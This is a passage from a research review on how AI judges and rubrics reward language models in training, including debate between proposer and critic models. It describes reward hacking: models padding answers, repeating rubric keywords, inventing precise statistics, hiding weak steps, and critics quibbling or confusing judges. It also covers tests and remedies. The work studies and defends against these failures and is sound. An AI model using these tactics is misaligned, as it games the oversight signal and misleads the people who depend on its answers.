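| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups and the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score did at least as well, and so did giving partial credit for incomplete groups. Gunjal and colleagues had also gotten their best results with one overall score. Requiring a response to meet every criterion in a group may therefore matter less than preventing each criterion from earning credit on its own.

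Every trained model in the table still gave less appropriate answers than the untrained one, whereas a model that learned by imitating high-scoring sample answers, with no rubric reward, scored 66.3 for appropriateness. Even with grouping, rewards add up across groups, so extra material can still earn more reward, and models trained with the full remedy wrote answers more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The scores in the table come from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians on a separate set of answers almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

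The failure of the new weights may be weak evidence about weighting in general, because the change may have been too small to matter, like the penalty of 2 in the invented example. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, which made up 13.5% of the total, and gave no weight to duplicates and formatting. In a rubric of 30 criteria that each started with a weight of 1, about four critical criteria would then be worth 12 together, while roughly 20 ordinary ones would still be worth 20.

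Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed faults that the rubrics left out, and one result in the table supports that explanation. The added criterion required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It helped about as much as grouping the original criteria, even though the reward was still a sum, partly because it resembled the criteria used in the test. It also carried a fifth to a half as much weight as the entire original rubric. The two explanations are compatible, and combining the added criterion with the rewritten groups worked best.

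Results differed in other domains. On a common test of appropriateness, training on separately scored criteria lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement in writing. In science, naming an item without analyzing it left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 tests, probably because many science criteria required a derivation. Detail may therefore help when it makes a criterion harder to satisfy by just naming an item, and do harm when it only adds more things to mention. But the science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria, so the study cannot separate the effect of harder criteria from that of fewer criteria.

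Adding up scores for separate criteria can also credit work that depends on an earlier mistake. For example, an answer with the wrong diagnosis might still earn points for explaining the treatment clearly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes recording which criteria depend on others, so that the reward can account for those dependencies.

### What an opponent might add and exploit

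A critic could help a judge avoid the three grading errors by pointing out that an answer covers only half of a compound criterion or never makes the required claim. It could also expose false statements the judge would have missed.

Some evidence for this comes from *RLAC* (2025), in which a model learned to write short biographies against a trained critic. The critic picked one fact that was probably wrong, and a separate program checked it against Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic earned 1 and the writer 0, however many other facts were correct. Otherwise, the rewards were reversed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, training reduced the average number of false facts in an eight-sentence biography from 12.0 to 3.0 and raised the number of correct facts from 22.5 to 24.3.

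Further tests with a smaller model showed that this result depends on the critic's learning and on the program's verdicts. When the critic did not learn, the writer also made fewer false statements, but partly by stating fewer facts overall. When the researchers replaced the program's verdicts with random ones, false facts became slightly more common than before training. The critic in *RLAC* gained only from real errors because the program, unlike a debate judge, could not be persuaded.

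In the invented example without a penalty, a critic in a debate would gain nothing by exposing the long answer's false statement, because no rubric item covers it. The critic could lower the proposer's reward only by disputing the items that check whether something is present, all of which the answer satisfies. With a penalty of 2, the critic could lower the reward by 0.2 either by exposing the false statement or by persuading the judge to reject one of the other items. Training would reinforce whichever tactic worked more often.

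Strict criteria can also give a critic more to dispute. If a rubric asks for hemodilution and an answer says that plasma increases more than red cell mass and "dilutes the blood", a critic could object that the term is missing. The proposer might respond by copying the rubric's wording. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that models can learn to repeat a rubric's keywords, for instance by writing that they have ensured safety, without doing what the rubric requires.

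Grouping criteria could make such objections more rewarding. Suppose a critic disputes every criterion in a perfect answer, and the judge wrongly accepts each objection 10% of the time, independently. The answer earns 0.9 on average if the criteria count separately, but only 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 if they are in groups of four that earn credit only when every criterion is met, and 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 with groups of six. Grouping discourages a proposer from padding its answer, but it would also encourage a critic to quibble. A word limit like the one Kenton and colleagues imposed would reduce the number of criteria a critic could dispute, but it would also restrict an honest critic whose opponent had made many mistakes.

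## How can judging instructions be written and tested before training on them?

A developer can anticipate some of a judging instruction's side effects by asking what behavior each clause would reward. Tests that take little compute, using prompted models, can then show whether the judge follows the instruction at all.

### Rewriting a vague instruction

Suppose a judge reads a solution, a critique and the proposer's reply, and must "choose the more convincing and rigorous argument". This instruction doesn't ask whether the answer is right. "Convincing" rewards whatever sways the judge, and "rigorous" lets a critic win by demanding a fuller proof. A more precise version might read:

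1. Decide whether the proposer's final answer is correct, not which side argued better.
2. Reject the answer only for a specific error that changes it. Redo the step yourself before you accept that the error is real.
3. Give an unanswered claim the weight it deserved when the speaker made it. Ignore an objection that the other side had no turn to answer.
4. Give no weight to a claim that you cannot check against the problem, the solution or the supplied sources.
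5. Ignore length, tone, formatting and any statement about who is winning.
6. If you are still undecided, report a probability of 50% instead of picking a side.

This is an illustration, and nobody has trained advocates on it. Each clause discourages some behavior but may invite another:

| Clause | Meant to discourage | May invite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Winning through style or demands for a fuller proof | Correct answers with unsound reasoning |
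| 2. Burden of proof | Vague complaints | Invented errors that sound specific |
| 3. Unanswered claims | Piles of weak claims, and attacks saved for the last turn | Leaving a strong objection unanswered in the hope that the judge finds it weak |
| 4. Uncheckable claims | Invented quotations and theorems | Real quotations that mislead, and the loss of sound arguments that are hard to check |
| 5. Presentation | Padding, capital letters and posing as the judge | Any persuasive style the list leaves out |
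| 6. Indecision | Guesses that always favor the same side | Confusing the judge to avoid a certain loss |

Kenton and colleagues trained advocates with a judge who was instructed to rule on the final answer, and the proposer became more accurate. But they did not compare that instruction with another, so it may have contributed little to the improvement.

Their experiment also suggests that the burden of proof belongs in the judge's instruction. They told most of their critics to look for "the single, outcome-changing error", but training overrode this because the reward did not depend on it. If the judge were given the same requirement and enforced it, it would affect the reward. Elasky and colleagues gave their judges a similar rule and later removed it along with three other clauses. The removal helped one judge and hurt another.

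The evidence on unanswered claims comes only from human competitions. The rule against late objections depends on the order of turns, because if the debate ended with the critique, the judge would have to ignore everything the critic wrote.

The fourth and fifth clauses may not be enough alone. Khan and colleagues' judges sometimes believed unverified quotations, and Kenton and colleagues' judge was swayed by persuasive tricks, despite instructions against both. Word limits worked better, probably because the penalty did not depend on the judge's restraint. When a program can enforce a rule, for instance by deleting unverified quotations or removing bold type, the developer should use the program instead of relying on the judge.

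No rule for undecided judges removes the incentive to confuse them. If undecided judges lean toward "correct", a proposer with a wrong answer can raise its reward from 0 to 1 by confusing a judge who would otherwise reject it. If they lean toward "incorrect", a critic can gain as much by confusing a judge who would otherwise accept a right answer. If they report 50%, either side can still gain by confusing a judge who would otherwise rule against it, but only half as much. In the closest test, which was preliminary, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws and found that debate then did no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse.

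### A published prompt with ranked criteria

The judge's prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* is much more detailed. It was written for debates about policy, which have no known right answer, and it ranks three principles:

1. Resolve each direct disagreement by quoting both sides and comparing their logic, evidence and rebuttals.
2. Identify each side's main arguments and weigh their consequences.
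3. Look for contradictions and unanswered arguments.

The judge must also ignore presentation, hold both sides to the same burden of proof, name a winner and give a confidence from 0 to 100. When an argument goes unanswered, the judge first assesses how strong it was when made, then how much the lack of a reply matters.

The debaters' prompt states that unanswered arguments count as conceded and that late replies are discounted, but the judge's prompt contains neither rule. A debater who followed its own prompt would therefore spend words answering weak points that the judge might have dismissed anyway. Carro and colleagues found that advocates adapt to what they read about a judge, so a developer who describes the criteria to them should check that the description matches the judge's instruction.

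Some of the judge's rules also conflict. The judge must favor specific evidence, such as statistics and named examples, but may not use outside knowledge. A judge who obeys both rules cannot catch an invented statistic, so training on these verdicts could reward advocates for making up precise figures. The judge must also consider whether a cited source is generally thought reliable, which requires outside knowledge. Telling the judge to put every argument in its strongest form could also reward vague arguments, because the judge fills in the missing steps.

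Six AI judges, two copies each of three models, applied this prompt to 60 debates. All six agreed in only 23, and seven debates split them three against three. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the time, although the researchers had tried to write balanced motions. The researchers considered the verdicts too unreliable to use for their main findings. The judges were inconsistent even with this detailed prompt, and because the researchers did not try a simpler one, it is unclear whether the detail helped or hurt.

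### Five tests before training

The following tests need a set of debates, preferably on questions with known answers. The set should be large, because a judge that is right 80% of the time could easily score from 74% to 86% on 200 debates by luck.

**The developer should reword the instruction without changing its meaning.** They should also repeat the original wording for comparison, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of essays and other texts with a paraphrased rubric and with one that listed the same criteria in reverse order. If rewording changes the verdicts much more than repeating does, the advocates' training will depend partly on accidents of phrasing. If the verdicts don't change, the judge may be following the instruction or ignoring it.

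**Reversing the meaning of an instruction** shows whether the judge follows it. The test is most informative when the developer reverses one clause at a time, on debates where that clause should matter. For example, suppose a clause tells the judge not to treat unanswered claims as conceded. The developer could collect debates in which one side left only weak claims unanswered, then tell the judge to treat unanswered claims as conceded. More verdicts should go to the side that made those claims. If they don't, the judge is not applying the clause, and advocates are unlikely to learn what it was meant to teach.

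**Swapping the sides** tests whether a judge's verdict follows the arguments, as it should. The developer keeps the speeches the same but exchanges their labels, and separately changes which side the judge reads first. If the verdict stays with a label or position, training will reward whichever advocate has it. In the policy debates, these swaps could have shown whether the judges favored the opposition's label or its place at the end of the transcript. If the opposition's arguments had kept winning after the swaps, the motions themselves may have been easier to oppose. In a debate between a proposer and a critic, the developer can swap only the labels, because a critique makes no sense before the solution.

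Developers can test judging instructions by comparing the judge's verdicts with and without the arguments. The judge first sees only the problem and the solution, then the full debate. If the arguments make the judge less accurate, as happened to the small model Gemma 3 4B in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, training will probably reward misleading arguments. If they make no difference, the advocates have little to gain from arguing well.

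If judging improves, the developer should check which errors became rarer. In the three pairings where debate helped Elasky and colleagues' judges, they accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often after debate than after consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough for this test. Training may still need rebuttals, since they helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

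A more precise version of this test deletes only the evidence that should decide the judgment. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a rubric item during training and had a model remove everything that satisfied the item. GPT-4o mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4 mini to 69.8%. When the model instead removed generic statements and kept the required content, the judges gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore had little effect on whether an answer earned credit. In a debate, the developer could delete the one sentence in a critique that identifies the real error and see whether the critic still wins.

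The developer keeps only the most successful of many arguments (best-of-N selection), such as the most damaging of 50 critiques of each solution, and measures the judge's accuracy again. The developer can do the same with arguments for wrong solutions. If accuracy falls as the number of samples grows, the judge has weaknesses that advocates would probably also find during training. Accuracy fell in this way when Arcadia Alignment chose programs only for their appeal to the judge.

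Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because sampling finds only tactics that the model already uses now and then. If a tactic appears in a fraction p of arguments, the chance of seeing it at least once in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A sample of 50 arguments has about a 39% chance of including a tactic that appears once in 100 arguments, but only a 0.5% chance of including one that appears once in 10,000. Training produces far more arguments than that, and once a rare tactic is rewarded, it becomes more common.

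### What to track during training

A judge that passes every test may still fail later, when the advocates have learned to write arguments that the tests did not include. The developer therefore needs to keep checking verdicts against known answers, on problems kept out of training. The average reward is not enough, as these invented figures for 100 solutions at each checkpoint show:

| Checkpoint | Correct solutions | Correct solutions rejected | Incorrect solutions accepted | Proposer's average reward |
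|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 9 of 60 (15%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.59 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 of 70 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0.65 |
| 3 | 70 | 26 of 70 (37%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0.65 |
| 4 | 60 | 23 of 60 (38%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 0.65 |

At the third checkpoint, training has begun to favor wrong answers, with an incorrect solution earning 0.70 on average and a correct one 0.63. Training still looks healthy by other measures. The reward has risen and leveled off, neither advocate dominates, and the proposer is as accurate as before. The proposer's accuracy drops only at the next checkpoint, and the problem never appears in the reward because the judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

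This could happen if the critic learned to quibble with every step a solution shows, while the proposer learned to hide its weak steps. Correct solutions with explanations would then lose to incorrect ones without them. The developer should therefore track both types of error.

A steady reward can also hide learning, because two advocates that improve together may keep winning equally often. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each advocate against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The proposer improved against a fixed critic for about the first 40% of training, and the critic improved against a fixed proposer for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently.

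How fast the judge's reliability falls may matter more than where it starts. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, with a rebuttal, started out less reliable than their standard judge without one, but its reliability fell at about the same rate. This may be why the proposer ended up almost as accurate.

When a task has no known answers, a stronger judge can serve as an occasional check. Yang and colleagues used one every 20 steps because it cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it could not by itself make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. A bias that changes with the model's writing could, which is a reason for people to read some transcripts too.

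### Four remedies, none tested on debate

Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. They tested the four below on single models or on judges alone, not on competing advocates. With competing advocates, they have tried simpler changes, such as word limits, rebuttals and draws.

**Rubric Dropout** randomly omits some of the rubric's items at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. All of a model's answers to the same question face the same items, which keeps their scores comparable. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. These are the stronger judge's average scores for the largest model late in training, with its best score at any point in brackets:

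| Share of items omitted | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 (31.2) | 50.4 (67.5) |
| About 30% | 29.2 (30.9) | 56.8 (69.4) |
| About 50% | 30.1 (31.5) | 57.4 (69.8) |

The best scores barely differ, so dropout mainly slowed the decline that followed rather than preventing it. On science questions, the model trained on the full rubric fell 21.5 points from its peak, and the one trained on half of it fell 16.4. On medical questions, omitting about 60% of the items was worse than omitting none.

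Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. If each item has a 50% chance of being dropped, both copies are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar items together, which raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is doubtful. It comes from the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the only case with two runs of each method. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, against 23.2 with no dropout. The reported gain uses the later pair of runs. In the earlier pair, dropping similar items together scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout. Differences of two or three points may therefore be luck, though the seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to luck.

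If a judge only rules on whether an answer is correct, its instruction has no rubric items to leave out. A developer could instead vary the instruction's wording from one training step to the next, so that advocates cannot rely on how the judge reacts to one phrasing.

**MetaRubric** revises the rubric as the model learns. For each item, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content, and supports that content with evidence. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. After each stage of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of items the model often fails, within limits that stop a minor item from outranking an essential one. Another model also proposes clearer wording for ambiguous items. The system accepts a revision only if it brings verdicts closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement is unchanged.

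Fan and Yoon tested three models on PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research:

| Model | Fixed rubric, standard training | Fixed rubric, best alternative training method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The gains over standard training reach 20.4 points, but the best alternative method achieved most of them without changing the rubric. Each result also comes from a single run.

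MetaRubric's final rubric was of little use by itself. On difficult health conversations, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after standard training on the original rubric, and 13.0 with MetaRubric, which revised the rubric during training. A new copy trained on the final rubric from the start scored only 9.0. The revisions may have helped because they addressed the mistakes the model was making at the time. If so, a developer could not simply borrow another project's revised rubric.

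In a debate, adjusting the weights could backfire. If a critic had learned to convince the judge with false objections on one item, the proposer would seem to fail that item often, and the item's weight would rise. The grading that sets the weights would have to leave out the critic's arguments to avoid this.

**RubricArmor** finds and fixes gaps in a rubric before training starts. For each question, one model writes an answer that satisfies every rubric item but has a serious defect, and a second model confirms the defect. A third then revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit, and a reviewer checks that the valid items are kept. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric requires only that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is revised.

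Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, measured how often the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics did this 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing a flawed answer, the figure was 71.7%. Asking a model to criticize its own rubric is therefore a poor substitute for attacking the rubric with flawed answers. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 items to 4.66, so the repairs did not work just by adding items.

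The researchers also trained three models on rubrics for 2,000 questions. Repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by small margins. The researchers did not track whether the models exploited the rubrics during training, so the evidence that repair prevents reward hacking is indirect. The method relies on an AI judge to recognize the defects, and that judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

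This remedy seems the easiest of the four to adapt to debate, because the fifth test above already produces the attacks. The attacks would need to include both wrong solutions that the instruction lets through and false critiques that it rewards.

**RULERS** fixes the interpretation of a rubric in advance. A model turns the rubric into a checklist once, and the judge uses that checklist for every text. The judge must quote evidence for its decisions, and a program checks the quotations where it can. Finally, a statistical model uses 200 texts that people have already scored to adjust the judge's scores to match how people use the scale.

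Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. When GPT-4o mini judged student essays, agreement was 0.46 if it simply read the rubric and gave a score, and 0.71 with RULERS. Adjusting the simple scores to the human scale raised agreement to 0.54, so about a third of the improvement required no checklist. Results for summaries were weaker, and other methods did better than RULERS with two of the four judges.

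The scores stayed fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reworded or reordered the rubric. But fixing the rubric's interpretation accounted for only a small part of the improvement in agreement. Agreement on the essays was 0.68 without this step, and the difference from the result with it was within the margin of error. Fixing the interpretation also cannot repair a vague rubric, because the checklist may preserve the vagueness.

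No model was trained on these scores, and Hong and colleagues warn that a standardized judge may be easier to game. Yang and colleagues developed Rubric Dropout because a criterion that never changes is also easier to game. The two methods could still be combined by fixing what each item means and varying which items count.
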